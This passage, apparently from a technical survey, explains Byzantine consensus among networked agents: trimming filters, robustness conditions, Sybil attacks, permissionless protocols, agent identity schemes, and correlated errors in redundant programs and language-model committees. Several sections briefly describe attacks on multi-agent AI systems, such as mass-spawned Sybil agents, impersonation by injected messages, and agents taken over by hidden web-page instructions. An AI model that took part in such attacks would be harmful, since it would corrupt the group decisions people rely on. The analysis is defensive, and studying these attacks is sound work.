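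For example, suppose f is 1 and an agent with the value 5 hears 1, 4, 6, 9 and 100. It drops 1 and 100, then averages 4, 5, 6 and 9 to get 6. The agent always keeps its own value, which it knows to be genuine, while the MSR rule would drop that value if it were extreme. The agent can also weight the remaining values unequally, as long as no weight falls below a fixed minimum.

The limit f can apply to the whole network or to each correct agent's neighbours. An *f-total* set contains at most f faulty agents in the whole network. An *f-local* set may be much larger, but it includes at most f neighbours of any correct agent. (LeBlanc and colleagues write F instead of f.) A network of 100 agents could contain 20 attackers and still meet the 1-local condition if no correct agent listened to more than one of them.

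LeBlanc and colleagues also distinguish Byzantine attackers from those limited to local broadcast, or *broadcast attackers*, which they call "malicious".

Under any of these assumptions, W-MSR keeps every correct agent's value within the range of the correct agents' starting values in any network. But whether the agents converge on a common value depends on which agents receive values from which others.

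### Many links, but no agreement

W-MSR can fail to bring agents to consensus even when all of them are correct. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent has links to the other three in its group and to two agents in the other group. The connectivity of this network is 5, so with relaying it could tolerate two Byzantine agents. Now suppose the agents use W-MSR with f set to 2, and one group starts at 0 and the other at 10. An agent at 0 receives 0 from the others in its group and 10 from its two neighbours in the other group. It drops both tens and stays at 0. The agents at 10 likewise drop both zeros, so the two groups never agree.

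The links fail to help because they are spread too evenly. If one agent in either group had a third neighbour on the other side, one outside value would survive its filter and it would begin to move. The network therefore needs a property that rules out such standoffs:

- A network is *r-robust* if, of any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group.

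*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that new information then always enters at least one of the two groups. The network of eight agents is 2-robust but not 3-robust. LeBlanc and colleagues give another eight-agent network that is 3-robust with a connectivity of only 3, so a network with lower connectivity can work better with the filter.

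Even that may not be enough if there are attackers. In another of their examples, f is 2 and the network is 3-robust, but in the two groups that disagree, the only members with three outside neighbours are the two attackers. By never changing their values, they keep the groups apart. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore also count how many members have enough outside neighbours:

- A network is *(r, s)-robust* if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s members of the two groups combined have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

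When s = 1, this is the same as r-robustness. The table lists the conditions under which W-MSR reaches agreement for any starting values and any attacker behavior.

| Attackers | Where they may be | Condition on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | At most f in total | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust, necessary and sufficient |
| Broadcast | At most f around any correct agent | (2f + 1)-robust is sufficient; (f + 1)-robust is necessary |
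| Byzantine | Either | The correct agents and the links between them form an (f + 1)-robust network, necessary and sufficient |

In the first row, an agent needs f + 1 outside neighbours because it may drop f of their values. The network needs f + 1 such agents because f of them may be attackers.

The second row allows any number of attackers overall, so counting well-placed agents no longer helps. Instead, each agent that is supposed to move needs 2f + 1 outside neighbours. Even if f of them are attackers and the filter drops f more, a correct one remains. With only 2f, an agent can get stuck. For example, if f is 1, an agent at 0 might have two outside neighbours, an attacker that always sends 0 and a correct agent at 5. The agent at 0 drops the 5 every time and never moves.

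A Byzantine attacker can also send each of two groups values that match what that group already believes. Its links therefore don't help the groups agree, and the condition in the third row ignores them. Designers usually don't know which agents will be attackers, but a (2f + 1)-robust network always meets the condition. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that such a network tolerates f-local attackers "for free".

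In fully connected networks, these conditions require 2f + 1 agents against broadcast attackers and 3f + 1 against Byzantine ones. Banning equivocation in exact consensus reduces the required number of agents by the same amount.

Robust networks can be sparse. LeBlanc and colleagues show that a network keeps its (r, s)-robustness if each new agent listens to at least r + s − 1 existing ones, whichever they are. To make a 3-robust network of 100 agents, a designer can start with five that are all linked to each other and link each newcomer to any three. The resulting network tolerates one Byzantine neighbour per correct agent and has 295 links, compared with 4,950 if every agent were linked to every other. Links can also fail some of the time, as long as the network is robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds. In a simulation with one broadcast attacker, LeBlanc and colleagues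 switched off about half the links in nine rounds out of ten, and the agents still reached agreement, but more slowly.

### The limit for any rule without memory

The standoff between the two groups might look like a weakness of trimming that a cleverer rule could avoid. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, proved that for Byzantine agents there is no cleverer rule, as long as each agent works only from its current value and the latest numbers from its neighbours. Their condition concerns every possible way of dividing the agents into four sets: a set of at most f suspects, two non-empty sets L and R, and a set C that holds everyone else. In each case, at least one of these must be true:

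- Some member of L hears from at least f + 1 agents in C and R.
- Some member of R hears from at least f + 1 agents in C and L.

Suppose neither is true for some division. Let every agent in L start at 10, every agent in R at 20, and those in C somewhere in between. Let the suspects be Byzantine and send 9 to L and 21 to R. Each agent in L then receives at most f values above 10 and at most f below it. If the senders of the high values are Byzantine, the correct values are 9 and 10, and the agent must not go above 10. If the suspects are Byzantine, no correct value is below 10, and the agent must not go below it. The agent cannot tell which is the case, so it has to stay at 10. The agents in R stay at 20 for the same reason, so the next round starts from the same position.

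Vaidya and colleagues proved that the condition is also sufficient. When it holds, each agent can drop the f highest and f lowest numbers it receives and average the rest with its own. This trimming rule therefore works in every network where some memoryless rule does.

A single missing link per agent can violate the condition. Suppose seven agents, numbered 0 to 6, are arranged in a circle and each sends its value to the next five, missing only one other agent. With every link in place, the group could tolerate two Byzantine members, but with these links missing it cannot. For example, let agents 5 and 6 be Byzantine, agents 0 and 2 start at 10, and agents 1, 3 and 4 start at 20. The Byzantine agents send 9 to the agents at 10 and 21 to those at 20. Agent 0 receives 9, 9, 10, 20 and 20, drops two values from each end, and stays at 10. Agent 1 receives 10, 20, 20, 21 and 21 and stays at 20.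 The other three honest agents also keep their values, so the group never agrees.

A network of eight agents linked like the corners of a cube, each to three others, has connectivity 3, which is enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent if the agents relay messages. Without relaying, the top and bottom faces can hold different values forever, because each agent has only one neighbour on the opposite face and discards that neighbour's value as extreme.

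The condition implies that there must be more than 3f agents and that each must hear from at least 2f + 1 others. A *core network* satisfies it with 2f + 1 central agents that are linked to each other and to everyone else. For 20 agents and one fault, this requires three central agents and 54 links, compared with 190 links if every pair were connected. Such a team can tolerate a Byzantine member even if it is one of the central agents, which a team with a single coordinator cannot do. In an asynchronous network, each agent must hear from at least 3f + 1 others, and the group needs more than 5f members, as in the fully connected case.

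The guaranteed speed of convergence can be low. If each agent averages four numbers and information takes three rounds to travel from one part of the network to the rest, Vaidya and colleagues prove only that the spread of the agents' values shrinks by at least 1/128 every three rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and real runs may converge much faster.

### Checking whether a network is robust

The definition of robustness covers every pair of disjoint groups of agents, and the number of pairs grows from about 2.4 million in a network of 14 agents to about 100 trillion in a network of 30. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check an arbitrary network. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram later showed that the problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for all networks almost certainly does not exist. Small networks can still be checked by brute force. Anand and Pappas, who put such filters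 around language models, tested Vaidya and colleagues' condition on their network by going through every partition.

For larger teams, building a robust network is easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. The rule for adding agents builds such a network, and recent work, including *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), also studies how to construct them.

### Lies within the normal range

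The filter keeps the result within the range of the correct agents' values, but an attacker that stays inside that range can still influence it. In the group of four, D could have sent everyone the same number between 10 and 20. Each correct agent would then have dropped a 10 and a 20 and averaged 12 with D's number. All three would have agreed immediately on a value that D could set anywhere from 11 to 16, while the average of the correct values was 14. LeBlanc and colleagues saw the same in a simulation with 14 agents whose starting values lay between 0 and 1. Their attacker could not push the others out of that range, but it could potentially have steered them to any value within it by holding that value from the start.

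This does not break the guarantee, which requires only a value within the range of the correct agents' starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues consider that reasonable when any value in the range is acceptable, as when working sensors measure the same temperature and differ slightly. If the correct agents start at 0 and 100, the guarantee is weak because it allows any value from 0 to 100.

The filter also loses the true average when no agent is lying. If D is correct and holds 30, the four values average 18, but every agent drops 10 and 30 and arrives at 16. An error of this size may not matter for thermometers, but it matters more when one agent knows something the others don't. Suppose seven agents estimate how long a repair will take. Six say two or three hours, and the seventh, which has noticed a cracked pipe, says forty. The filter discards the seventh estimate, though it is the best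 informed, just as it would discard an attacker's.

### Values with several parts

Trimming requires values that can be sorted from low to high, and a proposal with several parts has no single order. Trimming each part separately can give absurd results. Suppose A, B and C each want to spend the whole budget on a different one of three projects, and D, which is Byzantine, proposes 0% for all three. For each project, an agent sees one proposal of 100% and three of 0%. It drops the 100% and one 0%, and the remaining two average 0%. The group agrees to spend nothing, although every correct agent wanted to spend the whole budget. The 0% for each project is within the range of the correct proposals for that project, but any weighted average of those proposals would spend the whole budget.

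A stricter guarantee would require the result to be a weighted average of the correct agents' whole proposals, which takes more agents. Suppose four drones must agree on a meeting point in space, one may be Byzantine, and their proposals are the corners of a triangular pyramid. If the fourth drone is Byzantine, the meeting point must lie in the triangle formed by the other three proposals. The same holds for each of the other drones, so a safe point would have to lie on all four faces of the pyramid, and no such point exists. Four agents are enough, however, to agree on a single number.

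In 2013 Mendes and Herlihy, and separately Vaidya and Garg, worked out how many agents are needed. If each proposal consists of d numbers, exact agreement in a synchronous network takes at least the larger of (d + 1)f + 1 and 3f + 1 agents. Approximate agreement in an asynchronous network takes (d + 2)f + 1. The drones therefore need a fifth member in a synchronous network and a sixth in an asynchronous one.

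The synchronous number is enough because Helly's theorem guarantees that a safe point exists. A point is safe if it lies in the convex hull of the proposals from every set of n − f agents. Any d + 1 of these sets leave out at most (d + 1)f agents between them, which is fewer than n, so at least one agent belongs to all d + 1 sets and its proposal lies in all their hulls. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 of the hulls share a point, all of them do.

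These bounds make the strict guarantee impractical for long lists of numbers. If a proposal consisted of 1,000 numbers, as in the numerical representation of a text, a group would need 1,002 members to tolerate one Byzantine agent. Designers of learning systems often trim each number separately and accept the weaker guarantee. Written answers have no natural order, so a filter must rank them by some score. In Lee and colleagues' method, each receiving agent assigns its own scores.

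### Agents with different objectives

In *distributed optimisation*, each agent knows only its own costs, and the agents look for the value that minimises the sum of everyone's costs. Suppose the group must choose a number x, and A's cost is (x − 10)², B's is (x − 12)² and C's is (x − 20)². The sum is smallest at 14, the average of the three preferred values, so finding the best choice here is the same problem as finding the average.

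It also fails for the same reason. Suppose D claims that its cost is (x − 100)². If that is true, the best choice for all four agents is 35.5. But D may be lying, or it may be a correct agent with unusual needs. The other agents cannot tell which from any message, so the group cannot guarantee the right answer in both cases.

Su and Vaidya proved that the correct agents cannot in general minimise the plain sum of their own costs. They designed algorithms with the weaker goal of minimising a weighted sum of those costs, in which at most f of the correct agents may have negligible weight. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's work on sparse networks, agents alternate between filtering their neighbours' values, much as in W-MSR, and taking a small step towards their own preferred value. If the network is sufficiently robust, the correct agents end up at a common value between their lowest and highest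 preferred values, which are 10 and 20 in the example. Lee and colleagues cite later extensions to distributed learning, and applications to robotics and smart grids.

The exact optimum is attainable if the costs overlap enough, a condition Gupta and Vaidya (2020) call *2f-redundancy*. It requires that any n − 2f of the correct agents have the same best choice as all the correct agents together. The group accepts n − f reports because it can rely on only that many agents to report truthfully, but f of those reports may still be false, so as few as n − 2f true ones may support the result. If those few determine the best choice, the false reports cannot change it.

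With four agents and one fault, any two of the three correct agents must together have the same best choice as all three. A, B and C fail this test because A and B together would choose 11, A and C 15, and B and C 16. They would pass if all three preferred 12. This redundancy is plausible when the agents hold separate measurements of the same thing, though noise makes it only approximate. It is much less likely when they represent people who want different things, and adding more such agents does not create it.

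## Who counts as a member

Every bound so far counts the names on a fixed list of members. Suppose ten correct agents vote without signatures. If four Byzantine agents join them, the group has 14 members, and tolerating four faults takes 13. If a fifth joins, the group has 15 members, one fewer than it needs to tolerate five. An attacker who can add names to the list can therefore defeat ten correct agents by registering one machine five times.

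Signatures only increase the number of names an attacker must register, because each name can have its own valid key. In a synchronous network with signatures, ten extra names are enough to defeat ten correct agents. A larger group also requires the attacker to register more names, but this gives little protection if names are easy to create.

Douceur named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which he wrote in response to a challenge from Miguel Castro, one of the designers of PBFT.

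### Why members cannot check for themselves

Douceur's model favours the defenders. Every message reaches every agent within a known time, nobody can block the network by flooding it, and encryption works. But the agents know one another only through messages, and each must decide which names belong to separate machines. It can ask a trusted authority, test the names itself, or rely on names it has already accepted.

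Without an authority, an agent can confirm that two names belong to different machines only by having them do something at the same time that one machine could not. For example, it could send each name a puzzle that takes about a minute to solve, or a large file of random data to store. Such a test limits the number of names an attacker can use only in proportion to its resources. If the weakest correct member can pass, a machine five times as powerful can pass under five names.

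The agent must also test all the names at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can solve a puzzle for its first name, then one for its second, and so on without limit. Storage tests can avoid this problem, because the agent can force the machine to keep the file by repeatedly asking for random excerpts from it. But correct members would also have to give up most of their storage.

Members could share the work of testing names by accepting any name that enough others vouch for. If two vouchers are required, a machine powerful enough to pass the test under two names at once can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. A machine that can pass under only one name at a time can also gain extra names if the members run their tests at different times. For example, if ten correct agents run their tests in five pairs, one pair after another, the machine can pass each pair's test under a different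 name. Each of its five names then has two correct agents vouching for it, so all ten agents accept all five names, which is enough to defeat their consensus.

Douceur concluded that a system can do without an authority only if all members have nearly equal resources, test every name at the same time, and require more vouchers than there are faulty members, conditions he considered unrealistic in a large system. His proofs concern what a machine can compute, store and send, so they also apply when the members are language models. For example, an agent that interviews newcomers cannot tell ten machines from one machine with ten times the resources.

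Designers may depend on an authority without noticing. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a storage system that derived each machine's name partly from its internet address. It therefore relied on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of addresses. He warned that a privacy feature then proposed for internet addresses would remove much of the protection this gave.

### Votes that cost something

A group can tie votes to something scarce instead of deciding which names are genuine. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) ties votes to computing power, because one vote per internet address would favour anyone who could obtain many addresses. Machines record payments in a chain of blocks. To add a block, a machine must find, by trial and error, a number that makes the block's digest begin with a set number of zeros. When chains compete, the machines extend the one that took the most work. A machine finds no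 more blocks under ten names than under one. The group also doesn't have to test everyone at once, because each new block takes new work.

A payment in such a chain is never completely final. By Nakamoto's calculation, an attacker with 10% of the computing power has less than a 0.1% chance of reversing a payment once five more blocks follow it. The same assurance requires 24 blocks if the attacker has 30% of the power, and 340 if it has 45%. An attacker with half the power or more always succeeds eventually.

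This calculation assumes that all the other machines work on the same chain, although an attacker may try to split them. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2024) analysed the protocol without that assumption in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, first published in 2015. In their model, the number of participants is fixed but unknown to them, and nobody can tell who sent a message. They proved that the record of payments is secure if the attacker has less than half of the computing power and messages spread much faster than new blocks appear. The slower the messages, the smaller the attacker's share must be. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and its messages take seconds, but some other currencies chose intervals as short as a minute, and an honest majority may not be enough to secure them.

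Garay and colleagues also found that an attacker can supply more than its share of the blocks, up to half of them with a third of the computing power. A group that reaches consensus by taking the majority of the values in its blocks must therefore keep the attacker below a third of the computing power, though a more elaborate protocol raises the limit back to half.

Many newer blockchains count *stake*, the amount of their own currency that a member has locked up, and some confiscate it from members who cheat. Splitting stake between several names does not increase the total. Other systems use a *social graph*, a network of who trusts whom. An attacker can create any number of names that trust one another, but it gains influence only through links from correct members, so the number of those links limits its influence. An authority that issues certificates can limit how many names each applicant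 holds, but only if it checks applicants properly.

### What openness costs

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) proved in *Permissionless Consensus* that consensus is impossible in a fully open group without a scarce resource to limit votes. They ranked settings by how much the members know about who is taking part. The table assumes signatures. It gives shares of computing power or stake, except in the last row, which gives shares of the members.

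| Setting | What members know | Example | Byzantine share, synchronous | Byzantine share, partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing about who is taking part | Bitcoin | Below 1/2, using random choices | No guarantee, even with no Byzantine members |
| Dynamically available | A changing list, but some members on it may be absent | Ouroboros | Below 1/2, using random choices | No guarantee, even with no Byzantine members |
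| Quasi-permissionless | A changing list, with all correct members on it active | Algorand | Below 1/2 | Below 1/3 |
| Permissioned | A fixed list | Tendermint | Below 1/2 | Below 1/3 |

In the fully permissionless setting, a protocol without random choices may never finish, even if the network is synchronous and the attacker controls only a tiny share of the computing power. A group with a fixed list of members faces that problem only when message delays have no bound.

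Under partial synchrony, absent members cause the same problem as crashed ones. Agents cannot tell whether silent members have left or their messages are just late, so two parts of a divided group may reach different decisions. Waiting for a majority of the listed members would prevent this, but the group would stop forever once more than half of them had left.

Allowing members to be absent can also slow decisions in a synchronous network. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that if members may come and go, no replication protocol can be safe and live and also decide faster whenever messages travel faster. A team of language models would have to set its time limit by the slowest plausible reply, and its decisions would still depend on that limit when replies came quickly.

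If every correct stakeholder stays active, a protocol can tolerate an attacker with less than a third of the stake. But stake changes hands, so the guarantee also assumes that the payments the group approves never give the attacker too much of it. Members who have sold their stake have little reason to protect their old keys, and an attacker who buys those keys can sign a false history that starts from the time when they were valid. The keys of retired AI agents could pose the same risk.

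An open group would have difficulty reaching consensus even if every agent had exactly one name. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite work by Khanchandani and Wattenhofer on groups whose members are always active and have one name each, but do not know how many members there are. If fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine, such a group can reach consensus in a synchronous network but not in a partially synchronous one.

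One proof shows that signatures help much less if members do not start with one another's public keys. Fewer than a third of the members can then be faulty, even in a synchronous network. For example, A may show B a message signed with a key that A says belongs to C, while C gives B a different key. B cannot tell whether A invented a key or C handed out two.

### What agent identity schemes count

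AI agents make it easy for one person to hold many identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, says that creating another agent identity costs almost nothing, because an attacker can start thousands of agents with a program. Testing the agents' resources would do little to prevent this, since the attacker could rent enough computing capacity to pass the tests for all of them at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. If each agent had one vote, those people would have an average of about 88 votes each.

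A company that runs all its own agents can keep the membership list itself, but its software must check who sent each message. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes systems that identify an agent only by its position in the workflow. When the coordinator retries a failed call, it accepts an answer from any process that responds in that position. This pattern appeared in 77 (52.4%) of the recorded runs examined, though the figure seems to count opportunities for attack rather than attacks. Other systems infer identity from role descriptions or the conversation. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an attacker can fake these by injecting a message. The company must also decide whether an agent that starts subagents may give them votes. If it may, one manipulated agent can carry out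 a Sybil attack from inside.

Credentials stop one agent from impersonating another, but one party can still hold many credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats a "Sybil swarm", in which every identity is individually valid. A scheme's protection therefore depends on whether it counts agents, operators or humans as members.

*ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents that deal with strangers, counts members by agent, giving each one an entry in an identity registry on a blockchain. Clients can leave feedback on an agent, or validators with stake at risk can check its work by repeating it. Neither method shows whether two entries have the same owner.

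Reputation systems usually count agents too. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers under four names and uses three of them to report good experiences with the fourth, which is Douceur's vouching problem. *Deliberative Curation* gives newcomers only a small vote and makes each name earn a larger one. But if a newcomer's vote were worth 1% of an established member's, 500 newcomers would carry as much weight as five established members. In a group with ten established members, they would hold a third of the total vote, enough to defeat consensus. The proposal therefore calls for further measures, such as limits on how fast anyone can create identities and a registration cost for each operator. Letting trust spread only from a few chosen agents would also help, though language models may trust too easily because, as Reid and colleagues note, training disposes them to cooperate.

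*Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats operators as the members. Each agent identity must belong to a user account, and each account requires cryptographic proof that someone has verified the legal entity behind it. Registering a new operator therefore costs money, but one person can still register several by owning several companies.

*Proof of personhood* counts humans. In Reid and colleagues' version, each person can get at most one root credential, and every agent's identity leads back to a person, so others can see when several agents share the same person. The checks would probably rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to extend to everyone. People might also lend out their credentials, much as teams of paid reviewers already post fake reviews online.

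None of these schemes covers every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but nobody has the authority to require people who host their own agents to use one. Where identity is optional, an agent that has cheated can return under a new name.

The group should give each operator one vote, however many agents it runs, because one operator's agents can all become Byzantine together. Suppose a protocol for ten agents tolerates three Byzantine members, and one operator runs four of the ten. If that operator is dishonest, or an attacker steals its account, all four become Byzantine and the guarantee fails. With one vote per operator, a group of ten agents run by four operators has four votes and tolerates one bad operator.

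Protocols for language models often start from a list of members that someone else has already checked. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) present a protocol for open blockchain networks, in which some agents write answers and others, the evaluators, score them. The protocol combines the scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. Jo and Park assume that most evaluators are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. If one operator ran five of nine evaluators and had all five send the same scores, the geometric median would equal those scores whatever the other four sent.

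Counting operators still does not protect against an attacker who takes over other people's agents, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. Each of those agents has a separate, genuine owner, so they all keep their votes. Separate operators may also run copies of the same model, and those copies can fail together without any attacker.

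## Whether members fail independently

The theorems do not assume that members fail independently. Byzantine agents may collude, as He and Yu point out, and a protocol for ten agents works with any three of them faulty, whatever the cause. Independence matters when an engineer must argue that a fourth fault is unlikely. Engineers usually multiply probabilities, so if each agent fails one time in ten, they calculate that two particular agents fail together one time in a hundred. This is correct only if one agent's failure does not make the other's more likely.

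Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and ordinary software takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong when at least two agents are wrong, and how often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| No two agents are ever wrong on the same question | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 2.8% |
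| Half the questions fool nobody, and each agent independently gets 20% of the others wrong | 5.2% |
| All three agents are wrong on the same questions | 10% |
| Whenever one agent is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too | 15% |

In the last case, voting does worse than asking a single agent. Testing the agents one at a time does not distinguish these cases, because every agent scores 90% in all of them.

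It is often fair to assume that hardware parts fail independently, because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts this assumption for hardware that wears out, but warns that it does not carry over to software, whose faults are design mistakes. Even hardware can have a *common-mode fault*, a single cause that makes several parts fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

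### Programs written by separate teams

Running one program on three processors gives no protection against a bug in the program. In the 1970s Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and his colleague Chen proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority of their outputs. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate teams would rarely make errors that coincide. If he was right, each version would need less testing, and the savings could help pay for the extra teams. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two different programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

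Avizienis had not quantified "rarely", so Knight and Leveson tested the stronger assumption that the versions fail independently. They published the full results in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 output values for each input with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

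Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with as many as eight failing on the same input. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

Voting did reduce failures in the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for a single version and about 40 for a group of three, a reduction by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed at most about 1.5 times per million inputs, a reduction by a factor of more than 400.

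Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical, though later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that quite different faults in unrelated parts of their own programs had caused failures on the same inputs. They also found no evidence that their critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also concluded that the programs did not fail independently.

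Another objection was that three versions with three different wrong outputs should not count as a failure, because the voter would detect that there was no majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that gives no output has also failed, since otherwise any program could become perfectly reliable by aborting every time. Both sides have a point, depending on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs side by side, and its signals turned red when the programs disagreed, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe way to stop.

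### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why programmers who never communicate still fail together. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a newly written program fails on it. Two teams work separately, so the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance over inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so two teams using the same method can never do better than independence and nearly always do worse. In the third row of the table, θ is 0 for half the questions and 0.2 for the rest. Its average is 0.1, but the average of its square is 0.02, so two agents fail together twice as often as independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's programmers reported much the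 same difficulties when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be negative. For example, if method A fails on 20% of one half of the inputs and never on the other, and method B does the reverse, each fails on 10% of all inputs but they never fail on the same one. In theory, deliberately diverse methods can therefore have fewer failures in common than independent ones. In practice, it is hard to find methods whose weaknesses differ this much.

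Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, looked for such differences among AI systems by repeating the 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

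Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several coding tools. The published totals match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another ten. At 419 inputs in a million, 200 random tests would catch the mistake only about 8% of the time.

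Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful. One bad program with 10,469 failures greatly raises the single-program average, which would be about 173 without it. Voting is good at removing that kind of error because the other two members rarely share it. It can't correct the circle mistake when at least two members of a group make it, which, by the same reading of the totals, is true of about 31% of the groups.

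### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models learn from overlapping text, so they may find the same questions hard even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them.

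Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people would also tend to choose it. A voter accepts the shared wrong answer whatever the cause, but when the cause is the question, switching to another company's model may not help.

Models can also agree often just because they are accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree on at least that many. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the remainder by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The paper compares 130 models, each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers,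 and finds that more capable models score higher, meaning their mistakes are more alike.

This also weakens schemes in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

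Both studies predate the current generation of models, but more recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one. Fifteen models with independent errors would reach about 98% by majority vote even if each were right only 75% of the time.

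For numerical answers, correlation limits how much averaging can help. If n estimates have equal error variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Three such models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 1.3. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, and at 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1. Part of the correlation may have little to do with the models, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

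Giving copies of one model different roles seems to add little diversity. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) had three copies of a Qwen model solve 100 school mathematics problems, one as a methodical solver, one as a sceptical verifier and one as a concise expert. The paper converted each copy's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.888, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. By another measure, the *effective rank*, the three explanations contained about 2.2 independent directions instead of 3. This is weaker evidence than the studies of shared errors, because two correct solutions to the same problem will naturally resemble each other, and the paper says that its measure partly mixes similarity of topic with similarity of reasoning.

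How strongly errors correlate depends on the task and the measure. Patel and colleagues reported a correlation far below the 0.77 for forecasts, so a team cannot assume that a figure from one study applies to its own work.

### What a shared cause does to the error rate

If a false document that persuades enough agents to carry the vote turns up in 1% of cases, the team is wrong at least 1% of the time, however many agents it has. In general, the error rate cannot fall below the probability that a shared cause misleads enough agents to decide the vote. Adding agents reduces only the errors above this minimum.

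If a shared cause misleads a majority of the agents in 1% of cases, and each agent is independently wrong in 5% of the others, a majority vote fails in about 1.7% of all cases with three agents, 1.1% with five, and 1.0% with thirteen. The Six Sigma Agent's calculated rate of a few failures per million would therefore be possible only if shared causes misled a majority less often than that. Going from three agents to thirteen takes ten more model calls per question, and the money may be better spent on checking the documents.

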